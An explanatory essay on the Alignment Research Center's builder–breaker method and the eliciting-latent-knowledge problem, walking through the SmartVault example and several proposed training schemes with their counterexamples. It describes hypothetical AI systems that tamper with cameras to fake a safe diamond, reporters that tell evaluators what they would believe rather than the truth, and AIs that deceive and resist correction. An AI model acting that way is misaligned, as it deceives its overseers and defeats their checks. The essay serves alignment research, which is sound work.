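# The builder–breaker method in AI alignment and its bet that a general solution exists

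## What is the builder–breaker method, and what problem was it made for?

The builder–breaker method is a way to research AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. A builder proposes an algorithm for training a safe system, and a breaker looks for a plausible situation in which the algorithm would produce an unsafe one. If the breaker finds even one such counterexample, the builder has to look for another algorithm. Nobody has to run any code, and one researcher can play both roles.

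The method comes from Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit he founded, which does mostly theoretical work. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) described his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He was concerned with what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applied the method at length to the problem of how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. This problem is known as ELK.

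### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but the actuators are too complicated for them to operate, so an AI does it. The core of the AI is a predictor. It takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the SmartVault takes those actions. People rate these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for an action sequence whose predicted video should get a good rating.

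The search looks for actions after which the camera shows a diamond, whether or not the real diamond is still there. Stopping the robber is one way to get that result. Others are to let the diamond be stolen and leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or to feed the camera a false picture. These all look the same on screen, so the ratings don't favor the plan that protects the diamond.

The obvious remedy is more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to depend on them. Nobody can know in advance whether a cleverer planner could defeat the extra sensors, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system.

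They would rather use information the predictor already has. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the robber has left with the real one. It must then represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it would have predicted an empty pedestal. In that loose sense, the model "knows" about the tampering. If the people rating the videos could ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that knowledge, they could reject every plan for which the answer is no, without needing to understand how the theft worked.

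### Two reporters with the same score

This calls for a reporter, an extra output on the predictor that shares its internal computation and learns to answer questions in plain language. People can't label the training cases that matter most, because those are the cases that fool them, but they can label easy ones. One approach is to have a weak AI run the vault, so that every robbery and every attempt at tampering is obvious, and train the reporter on people's answers. The hope is that it will keep answering honestly when the plans get harder to follow.

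To see how this could go wrong, suppose the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones feeding into it. The people's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Training could then produce either of two quite different reporters.

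The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the people's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond and gives the human name for its location. The **human simulator** uses much less of what the predictor has worked out. It infers what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

| Is the diamond still in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label this case? |
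|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly carries it off | No | No | Yes |
| A fake replaces it and looks perfect on camera | No | Yes | No |

Only the last case separates the two reporters, and it can't appear in the training data with a reliable label. The simulator is built to give the same answer as the human label on every training case. The translator also gives that answer wherever the people and the predictor are both right, so on those cases the two reporters make no errors and get identical loss, the score that training tries to minimise. If people mislabel even one case that the predictor gets right, the simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistake. It is unclear which of the two training would find, and Christiano and colleagues consider that uncertainty reason enough to look for something better.

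The vault is a caricature, but the same difficulty arises elsewhere. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, gives the example of a language model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Its developers can mark such answers wrong and sensible ones right, but the examples will still fit "tell the truth" and "tell the questioner what the questioner believes is true" equally well.

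Researchers still use the distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses both reporters to describe models whose internal features track the truth while their outputs fit what an evaluator can see. A 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog lists eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

### A round of the game

The story of the two reporters was itself one round. Christiano and colleagues break a round into five steps:

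1. The builder proposes a training strategy, here training on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. In this round the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that they hope training will produce in that case: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, the human simulator.
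5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, either by asking for more detail until a contradiction turns up or by arguing that the strategy would learn the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins that argument, the breaker goes back to step 2 and tries another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder goes back to step 1 and needs another algorithm.

The bar for "plausible" is low. Christiano and colleagues expect a real model to be much messier than one big Bayes net. But a Bayes net predictor is logically and physically possible, so a strategy has to work on it, however unlikely it is. They do exclude some cases, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they think the usual techniques for discouraging gratuitous complexity would get rid of it.

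Step 5 can overturn a counterexample, at least for a while. Christiano once had a failure story about an AI that predicted the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. The story turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have been part of what it had to simulate. But an AI with an alien picture of the world, simpler than a full simulation, led to the same problem, and he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

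For ELK, the breaker also has to show that the model knows something it isn't reporting. The model must understand the question, which it presumably does if it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case involving diamonds and rooms. Its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must know that. This is clearest when it correctly predicts all the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake in its place meets the standard. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, which the breaker is supposed to avoid. Ajeya Cotra, replying to a reader under *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the work, added that the method of theft may be beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone.

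There is no formal definition of "knows" here, so human judgment settles disputes. Christiano and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the schemes they have looked at fail in clear cases, where nobody would argue about the word. That is reasonable as long as schemes keep failing that badly, but a scheme that survived would only have been shown to handle the clear cases.

### The limit on cost

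A builder with unlimited resources might win through sheer effort, for instance by having people and machines study the predictor until they understood all of it. The rules therefore require a scheme to be competitive, meaning that it takes only slightly more resources than training the same system without the alignment method.

Christiano and colleagues define the requirement relative to an "unaligned benchmark", a model M that developers train to minimise some loss L without attention to safety. The builder must supply a modified model M⁺ that can also answer questions, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. M⁺ must run in about the same time as M, and its loss L(M⁺) must be close to L(M) when nobody asks it anything. Most importantly, M⁺ must not answer a question Q with A while unambiguously knowing that some other answer A′ is better.

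The cost limit exists because a safe system that is much slower or more expensive may not displace a dangerous one. If systems like the SmartVault turn out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to build them. Theory alone can't settle how much extra cost is tolerable. Christiano notes that an argument might show the overhead to be bounded without showing whether the safe system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much, which somebody would have to measure.

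### Why the worst case

ARC would accept either of two results from the game. The first is a scheme that nobody can break on paper and that is ready to test in practice. Christiano put the chance of finding a scheme that looks unbreakable at between a quarter and a half. The second is a hard case that defeats every algorithm the players can think of and undermines their belief that ELK ought to be solvable at all. Christiano calls this a "victory condition" too, since it might show what makes alignment fundamentally hard. Neither result would be a proof, and he expects at best some convincing arguments and some years of failing to find a failure story, followed by far more applied work than theory.

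This standard is strange by the norms of engineering, where people usually ask how a design behaves under realistic conditions. Christiano and colleagues defend it because they worry that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may stop working soon after AI passes that level. For example, any method that relies on people catching the AI out could fail quickly once the AI is better than people in the areas that matter. There may be little warning and little time to develop a replacement. A method that works regardless of what the model has learned or how large it gets would not have this problem.

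The standard also makes the research quicker. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will usually behave, and researchers can go through many ideas on paper in the time it would take to implement one. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, from October 2024, restricts the worst-case assumptions to places where an algorithm's success at larger scale depends on unknown facts, such as how advanced systems will generalise from their training. The Alignment Research Center admits on its site that the method can miss strategies that would work because real models have some helpful structure.

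Five years later, Christiano still worries about timing but puts less weight on it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and that efforts to buy time would then gain months or years rather than decades. He now presents ARC's work as a backup plan for that case. This claim is weaker than saying that everyone needs a worst-case solution, and I find it easier to defend.

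### One solution or many fixes

Christiano hoped for a compact solution, meaning one general method that handles the core of alignment and is simple enough to state and analyse on paper. He preferred this to a scheme that works in every plausible case but needs a separate provision for each danger. He modelled this hope on machine learning, which he describes as resting largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well in practice.

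The alternative to a general solution is to fix problems as they appear. Developers watch how their systems fail, patch what they find, and apply the lessons to the next system, without ever having one method that covers everything. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, takes this approach in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe a related strategy, defence in depth, which uses several techniques at once because no single one guarantees safety. How much protection this gives depends on whether the techniques fail separately or together.

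The builder–breaker method can be useful even if alignment failures form a long tail, because developers can learn from a good counterexample what to watch for. But it is fully useful only if some scheme works in every plausible case, and researchers can hope to find that scheme on paper only if it is compact. So far, the breaker has kept finding cases where the proposed schemes fail. That could mean that no scheme works in every plausible case, or only that nobody has found one yet, and these possibilities call for very different research.

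## What must be true for the method to succeed?

The builder–breaker method is a search for one scheme that works whatever the world turns out to be like. Let W be the set of plausible worlds. A world here includes anything that could affect how the scheme performs, above all what training produces inside the model. The builder needs this to be true:

∃S ∀w ∈ W: S is safe in w, and S is competitive in w.

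In words, there is some scheme S that is both safe and competitive in every plausible world w. It is easy to confuse this with a weaker claim that has the quantifiers the other way round:

∀w ∈ W ∃S: S is safe in w, and S is competitive in w.

This only means that every world has some scheme that works there, and the scheme could differ from world to world. That would be enough if developers knew which world they were in. But they have to choose a training method before they know what it will produce, so they can't choose the scheme based on which world they are in.

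A scheme that satisfies the stronger claim saves them that work. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the researcher Buck Shlegeris compares this with the invention of public-key cryptography. Cryptographers assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody is listening, because a method that works under that assumption also works under any milder one, while a method that works under a milder assumption may fail under the stronger one.

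### Searching by counterexample

A commenter on *My research methodology* recognised the procedure as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which computer scientists already use to write programs automatically. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a version in which a programmer leaves out some details of a program and software fills them in. The finished program has to give the right result for every input, so CEGIS is also a search for one thing that works in all cases. Lecture notes from the University of Washington express it with the same two quantifiers.

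One small problem in those notes is to find a constant c such that c × x equals x + x for every x. If the software first tries c = 5, a checker looks for an input where this fails and returns x = 1, because 5 × 1 is not 1 + 1. The software then looks for a constant that works when x = 1 and gets c = 2. The checker can't find any input where that fails, so the search ends after one counterexample.

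For alignment schemes, the loop would go like this:

1. Pick any scheme, and start an empty list of hard worlds.
2. Look for a world in which the scheme fails. If there is none, the scheme is a solution.
3. Otherwise, add that world to the list and look for a scheme that works in every world on it. If there is none, no solution exists. If there is one, go back to step 2 with the new scheme.

The method is attractive because nobody has to search over schemes and worlds at the same time. The breaker takes the scheme as given and looks for one world where it fails, while the builder only has to find a scheme that works in a short list of worlds.

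ARC plays a looser version of this game. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the builder usually begins with a broad idea that covers many possible training strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them with one counterexample. The builder fills in details only if the breaker has trouble. This can save a lot of work. But a human breaker who finds no counterexample may just have run out of ideas, whereas a program checker that finds none may have checked every input up to some size.

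### Three schemes and three worlds

The search can reject every scheme on offer even though every world has a scheme that works. Suppose there are three worlds and three schemes:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | Works | Works | Fails |
| Scheme B | Fails | Works | Works |
| Scheme C | Works | Fails | Works |

The builder starts with A, and the breaker points to world 3. The builder switches to B, which works in world 3, and the breaker points to world 1. The builder then tries C, the only scheme that works in both of those worlds, and the breaker points to world 2. The builder now needs a scheme that works in all three worlds, and there isn't one.

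The search has worked correctly. Every world has two schemes that work in it, but no single scheme works in every world, so the weaker claim is true and the stronger one is false.

A worst-case solution could be impossible even though there is no single world in which every scheme fails. The builder would then keep running into different problems, and the builder and breaker would never find the kind of hard case that ARC would count as a result.

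The builder can reply by combining the schemes. The developer would find out which world this is, then use a scheme that works there. In the example, the developer only needs to rule out one of the three worlds, because some scheme works in both of the others. The combination is a worst-case solution if the test is reliable and takes few resources in every world. If every test the developer can run gives the same result in all three worlds, the developer can only guess which scheme will work.

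For ELK, the hard part is testing whether training has produced the direct translator or the human simulator. People can't tell the two apart by asking questions whose answers they can check, so they would need other evidence, perhaps from the model's internals. A test that worked on every possible model would come close to solving ELK by itself.

### What a failed search proves

If A, B and C were the only possible schemes, the search would have proved that no worst-case solution exists. A program synthesiser can reach this kind of conclusion when there are only finitely many ways to fill the gaps in a program. But however many alignment schemes the breaker defeats, there are always others that nobody has proposed. In the example, combining the three schemes produced a fourth that wasn't in the table.

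Showing that no scheme works would require an argument that covers all of them at once. Computer scientists do sometimes find such arguments. Nancy Lynch, a distributed computing theorist, says she and her colleagues alternate between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it, switching whenever they get stuck. She warns against working only on the impossibility proof, since the task may turn out to be possible. Christiano also works in both directions. When he has a failure story for every algorithm he can think of, he tries to combine the stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible.

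A commenter on his post tried to do this for every competitive scheme that uses AI helpers to make or check other models. If no model is both capable enough to be a useful helper and weak enough for people to be sure it is safe without help from other models, the first useful helper may already be dangerous. The commenter compares this with evolution, where the first mammal was harmless but no use as a helper, humans might be useful but not safe, and nothing in between seems to have been both useful and safe. Under the rules of the game, such a gap only has to be plausible, so it would count against all these schemes unless the builder could show that it can't occur. The argument doesn't apply to schemes that don't use helpers.

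### Four assumptions

Even if a worst-case solution exists, researchers could still fail to get it. The hope of finding one on paper assumes that a solution exists, that it is compact, that people can find it, and that they can recognise it when they do.

A solution that works in every world may not be compact. If there were a million kinds of dangerous model, each with its own remedy, and a reliable test could tell them apart, then a scheme that ran the test and looked up the remedy would work in every world. It might take little compute to run, since each model needs only one remedy. But researchers would first have to discover a million remedies, and the result would look much more like a long tail of fixes than like the general method Christiano hoped for.

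A compact method could also work in practice even if it fails in the worst case. One very simple method is to train a reporter on questions that people can answer. In the worst case this produces the human simulator, but the method will still work if real networks nearly always learn the direct translator. Shlegeris makes a similar point about training in general. Training doesn't search for the most dangerous model, so if dangerous models exist but are rare, the risk depends on how rare they are. He doesn't extend this to a misaligned AI that already exists, because such an AI would look for gaps in its developers' defences.

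Another method that might work in practice is to build a predictor that works in terms people understand. According to a comment under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new ideas, ARC wasn't looking for this because the best predictor might be one that nobody can understand. Anyone willing to build it would then have an advantage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another alignment non-profit, was trying something of this kind. According to a comment under *ARC's first technical report*, it did so because it was quite sceptical that anyone could solve ELK in the worst case.

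Even a short solution may be hard to find. A 1,000-bit description is only about 125 characters of plain text, but there are 2^1000 possible descriptions of that length, too many to check one by one. Christiano and colleagues argue that the high standard helps because it leaves fewer schemes to search. This helps only if at least one of the remaining schemes is a solution.

Another commenter pointed out that Christiano was looking for a scheme for which nobody can think of a plausible failure, and that such a scheme could still fail. Christiano replied that the difference doesn't matter much until someone finds such a scheme. At that point, he said, the task more or less reverses, and researchers should look for a reason why there can't be a failure story. A good reason might serve as a strong argument that the scheme is safe.

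His experience suggests that it can take years to judge a scheme correctly. Until the middle of 2017 he thought that something like iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of a more capable system, might succeed without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental extra ingredients. Yet he remembers discussing one of the difficult examples, translation by people who know only one of the languages, at a workshop in about 2016. He thinks someone could always tell a story about how amplification might fail, but it took a long time to work out how serious the problems were.

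Cryptography is a mixed precedent. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these debates, asked Christiano why the difficulty of getting cryptographic security right hadn't made him more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano replied that for almost any practical system with a supposed proof of security, someone with a background in theory could quickly describe attacks that the proof doesn't rule out. He took this as a sign that people can foresee failures when they look hard enough. It also means that a proof can leave out the attack that matters. Christiano accepted that he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where the analysis had gone wrong in subtle ways.

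### Changing the problem

Whether a worst-case solution exists depends on which worlds are in W, and researchers disagree about which worlds are plausible. Christiano also lets himself change W during the search. If all his algorithms look doomed, he may add an assumption about the world and discard any failure story that violates it. In the example with three worlds, assuming that world 3 never happens turns A into a solution. An extra assumption can make it easier for a solution to exist but never harder, because a scheme that works in every world of a set also works in every world of any subset.

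Christiano gives the example of the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI could do whatever an equally capable unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the future. Anyone who accepts it can ignore stories in which people have a safe and competitive AI but still lose out because its rivals have some inherent advantage.

But the scheme's safety now depends on the assumption, so it helps if someone can check it. Christiano would be happy to rely on certain tasks being easy for models, such as modelling some aspects of human preferences. Researchers can test this directly, and if the models of 2021 could do a task, later ones probably can too. By contrast, assuming that training always produces the direct translator would solve ELK at once, but only by presupposing what a training scheme has to achieve.

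One reader of Christiano's post thinks alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions. The reader suggests assuming that a predictive model is very unlikely to predict that an AI's safety mechanisms will stay intact when the planned actions would remove them. Experiments with trained models could make this assumption more credible. But the goal would then change from safety in every plausible world to a low probability of failure, which is a more familiar goal in engineering.

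The builder can also leave W unchanged and give the scheme more information. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a recent example. It reports that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, had this property, the usual analysis of the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process too, and to record new structure as it appears. Scrambled weights remain a plausible case, but the scheme no longer has to work from the weights alone.

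### The odds Christiano gave

In 2021, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a scheme that looks unbreakable and about a 50% chance that one is possible at all. For ELK alone, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and noted that his co-authors had different views.

Suppose no flawed scheme would fool him and there is a 50% chance that a solution exists. Then a 25–50% chance of success overall implies a 50–100% chance of finding a solution if there is one. On these numbers, he was at least as worried that there might be no solution as that he might miss one that exists. If a flawed scheme could fool him, his chance of finding a real solution was below 25–50%.

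He based the 50% on what he described as a "soup of optimistic intuitions" and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns about the method. One reason for his optimism was that the problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier and he felt he had made a lot of progress since, though much of it was rediscovering things other people already knew. His other reasons are easier for an outsider to assess.

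One is the record of theoretical computer science and mathematics. Christiano thinks that researchers in these fields surprisingly often either solve a problem or see clearly why they can't. He mentions P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, as one that turned out to be hard. But he thinks such cases are rare.

Taken at face value, this record is evidence that the search will produce an answer, but that answer could just as well be that no solution exists. Christiano is somewhat optimistic because he also hasn't seen a good reason why alignment should be impossible. If it were impossible, somebody might have noticed why. Suppose the chance of a solution starts at 50%, and that if the problem were impossible, there would have been a 40% chance of someone discovering this by now. Since nobody has, the chance of a solution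 rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%. That increase is modest, and the lack of a solution so far is evidence against one.

The record may also make the field look better than it is, because academics typically pick problems they think they can make progress on, as Christiano notes in another context. Nobody picked worst-case alignment for that reason, and it is much less precise than most problems in the field. A theorist can specify every point and connection in a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can specify every detail of a world in which an AI deceives people. Christiano replies that cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. Cryptography shows that a vague problem can become precise, but it is weaker evidence that this one will, because problems that stayed vague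 didn't grow into successful fields that could be cited as examples.

Another of his reasons is the simplicity of modern machine learning, on which he modelled his hope for a compact solution. That simplicity is some evidence that a solution would be compact if one exists, but it is little evidence that one exists for the worst case. Developers trust their training algorithms mostly because they work on real data, and nobody has shown that the resulting networks generalise well in every plausible world. If anything, machine learning is a precedent for a compact method that works in practice without meeting ARC's standard.

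Christiano also has a strong intuition that egregious misalignment is avoidable. If he wrote some code and it began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would conclude that he had made a preventable design mistake. An early version of his post called this kind of misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who is much more pessimistic about alignment, objected that he and Christiano agreed it was the default result of optimising for almost anything. He worried that newcomers would think it happens only if someone adds unusual code to a model. Insecure software may also be the default, but programmers know how to write something better, whereas nobody could yet even outline a training method that avoids egregious misalignment.

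Christiano changed the wording but defended the idea with an analogy. Suppose unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record everything its owner types and send it to a stranger. In some sense, software written without extensive precautions does this by default. But it is an extreme failure, and programmers should be able to prevent it reliably by writing correct code, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He didn't claim this would be easy. He also rejected the inference from "most things one could optimise for lead to this" to "people who try to build useful AI will get this".

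Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet a newly finished bridge can safely be expected to stay up. Yudkowsky answered that this relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall, and that nobody could do this for AI. Christiano doesn't base his case on bridges. He says that if he were asked whether there should be a bridge design that stands up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?", but he has the opposite intuition about software and AI.

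Yudkowsky is right that the default outcome is bad if nobody has a method for avoiding it, but this doesn't settle whether such a method exists. His objection is even compatible with thinking the problem is definitely solvable. Christiano's analogy is also weaker than it looks, because programmers write an unzipping program themselves and can say exactly what it may do with a file, while developers of a neural network write a training procedure that produces a program they don't understand.

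In another exchange in the comments, a reader remarked that sitting on a live grenade is also a preventable mistake. Christiano answered that his claim would be trivial only if preventing the failure just meant not running the AI. A worst-case solution has to prevent the failure and still be competitive. The feeling that a well-designed AI wouldn't try to kill its makers is much weaker evidence that failure is avoidable in this stronger sense.

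## Which ELK schemes were tried, and what broke each one?

The builder–breaker search for an ELK solution has produced many broken schemes, most of them from the ELK report of December 2021 or a prize contest that ARC ran in January and February 2022. In the report, Christiano and colleagues start by improving the data the reporter learns from. When that fails, they try penalties meant to make training favor the direct translator over the human simulator.

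### Better training data

Training on questions that people can answer failed because the human simulator scores as well on them as the direct translator. Separating the two would require training data that includes cases that fool a person watching the video but that someone else can answer correctly.

A trusted person could create such cases by operating the SmartVault by hand and trying to fool the observers, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

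The breaker answers with a better simulator. It still reasons with human concepts, but more thoroughly than any person would, so it checks all 100 vulnerabilities. It misses the operator's trick only if the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator also gives the wrong answer, so the operator's tricks no longer distinguish the two reporters. Their answers differ only when the AI finds an attack that no operator could have planned. For example, the translator would report an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that people don't know about, but the improved simulator wouldn't.

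The builder next proposes that AI assistants teach people about transistors. The assistants would help with experiments and explain the results, so that operators could use the new knowledge to plan attacks and label them correctly. A simulator limited to the old human concepts would get those cases wrong. Making the assistants honest is itself an alignment problem. Proposed solutions include debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume that these solutions work and argue that the scheme fails anyway.

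Their counterexample is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than science would need. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model could easily take far more compute to train. Because a solution has to be competitive, the assistants get a limited budget, and the predictor may have learned things that people can't learn within it. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget allows will then get a perfect score in training and miss any tampering those people couldn't understand.

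The builder could win this round by showing that people with assistants can learn anything gradient descent can, about as efficiently. Christiano and colleagues would accept such an argument but don't see how to make it.

Imitative generalisation is the idea that, if gradient descent is the better way to learn, people might use it to improve their own picture of the world. A computer searches through possible changes to the human Bayes net for the one that lets people predict the videos best, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. The operator then plans and labels with the improved net. If the search works as well as ordinary training, people no longer fall behind the predictor.

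The builder hopes the search will fill in the facts about transistors without changing the variables for "diamond" and "robber". But the net that predicts best may have no variable for a diamond, or it may keep the variable and change its meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then predict exactly what the camera will show but not tell whether the diamond is in the room. This is an **ontology mismatch**, in which the predictor and the people divide the world into different things.

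The standard example of a mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues doubt that real mismatches will be so neat, and they suspect that this one would be fairly easy to translate. An AI might instead forecast events using alien principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual believes. They worry most that an AI's thinking will be a mess that a person wouldn't recognise as concepts at all. When they wrote, researchers could identify some structures inside large language models but not many others.

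They didn't think the mismatch left the builder stuck. Suppose aliens simulating our universe gave us the code. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but by watching the code run we might match it to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we had it. To turn that hope into a training method, though, somebody has to describe how they would recognise the right match for any net they might get, which is the original problem again.

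### Penalising complexity

The data schemes judge the reporter only by its answers. The builder can also look at how it produces them, by training it to minimise

error on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that the labels contain no mistakes, so both reporters have zero error and training should choose the one with the lower penalty.

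One obvious scheme is to penalise complexity. The simulator has to contain people's whole model of the world, while the translator only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept. With a small predictor, the translator could well be simpler. But the translator can get longer as the predictor grows, while the simulator's length depends on the human model, so with a large enough predictor the penalty could favour the simulator.

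Suppose, for example, that the simulator always takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, and the translator takes 200,000 bits plus 8 bits for each of the predictor's n variables.

| Variables in the predictor | Translator | Simulator | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 280,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Translator |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 8,200,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Simulator |

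The preference flips at n = 100,000, where 200,000 + 8n = 1,000,000. A larger λ doesn't change that point, because it multiplies both penalties by the same amount.

Christiano and colleagues work through a more careful case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of moving objects. The translator must store the full pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator stores how the objects behave, and its length grows more slowly. If the simulator in the example above took 1,000,000 + 2,000√n bits, the flip would still happen, but later, at about 216,000 variables.

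The builder could train a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator for questions about diamonds needs only a few concepts, whereas a simulator needs most of the human model to answer any question well. This gives the translator an advantage, but a large enough predictor still removes it. Christiano and colleagues concede that their example of ever deeper layers of physics isn't realistic and couldn't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They expect other kinds of mismatch to have the same effect.

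### Penalising computation

Penalising running time seems open to the same objection, because even a little work on each variable adds up if the predictor has 10¹³ of them. But the simulator has to infer hidden causes from the video as well as it can, which can be extremely hard. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and with a bigger predictor there may be more of it to reuse.

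The breaker replies that the training questions may not require hard inference. Decrypting a message is hard, but the predictor probably can't do it either, so the translator gains no advantage. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They couldn't rule out a clever dataset on which the translator would be fast enough for training to favor it. They would even accept a reporter that wasn't fully honest if it used a translator as a component, because the builder might be able to extract the translator.

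A related penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The simulator needs the finished video, while the translator can read the earlier results from which the predictor computes it. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the rest itself. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips some time later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator also needs the later result that the screen rips, because its answer depends on whether people will notice the theft.

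The breaker then describes a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera undetectably and takes the diamond only if the theft will go unnoticed. The predictor can now compute what people will believe before it computes what happens to the diamond. A reporter penalized for each additional variable can greatly reduce that penalty by stopping as soon as it finds that either the diamond will stay or people will think it did, and reporting that the diamond is safe. A reader commenting under *Prizes for ELK proposals* pointed out that this counterexample seems to need tampering in the training data, which would make it less worrying, and offered a version that doesn't.

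### Penalising reporters that work too widely

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and it would produce gibberish with a different predictor. The simulator only has to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. The builder can therefore penalize each reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

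The rationale is that a long translator also contains a lot of information about its predictor, so a description of the two together could be shorter than their separate lengths suggest. That would offset the extra complexity that made the translator fail in the earlier round.

But a simulator can also be made to work with only one predictor. It memorises what that predictor should look like, makes a random spot check before each answer, and outputs nonsense if the check fails. Memorising the predictor is easy if it has a short description, which is possible even if running it takes an enormous amount of computation. For example, the predictor might apply a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms.

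Christiano and colleagues raise a difficulty with their own counterexample. To predict a room with people in it, the predictor also needs information about how the room and the people start out, which can't be very short. They don't think this makes the penalty work, because the simulator captures the human part of the predictor just as well as the translator does, but they say the question isn't completely settled.

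### Penalising inconsistency

The simulator treats every case separately, so the builder might detect it by comparing answers across cases. Suppose two runs of the vault have nearly identical actions and videos, but the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter's answers mention tampering only in the obvious case, they probably reflect what a person would notice.

An appendix to the ELK report gives a subtler check. Let X be an innocent-looking event, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, that is a step towards corrupting the camera. After X, the predictor assigns 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People don't understand X and assign 1% to each outcome.

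When the video shows a safe-looking diamond, people would find tampering and a really safe diamond equally likely explanations, so the simulator splits the 50% evenly and assigns each a 25% chance. If the two were independent, both would be true about 6% of the time, but the simulator assigns that less than 1% because either one is enough to explain the video. The translator assigns them 49% and 1% with no such negative correlation, so penalizing the correlation favors the translator.

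The report claims that the simulator will always show the stronger negative correlation in cases like this. One reader of the contest announcement objected that the simulator's answers don't depend on how the predictor thinks the two events are related. This is a good objection, because if the predictor gave each event a 25% chance and ruled out both happening together, the translator's correlation would be slightly stronger than the simulator's, and the penalty would fall on the wrong reporter.

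The broader hope is that lying consistently takes more work than telling the truth, because a reporter can't predict which of exponentially many other cases people will compare with the current one. There is an encouraging parallel in complexity theory, where a weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning two powerful provers that can't communicate than by questioning one.

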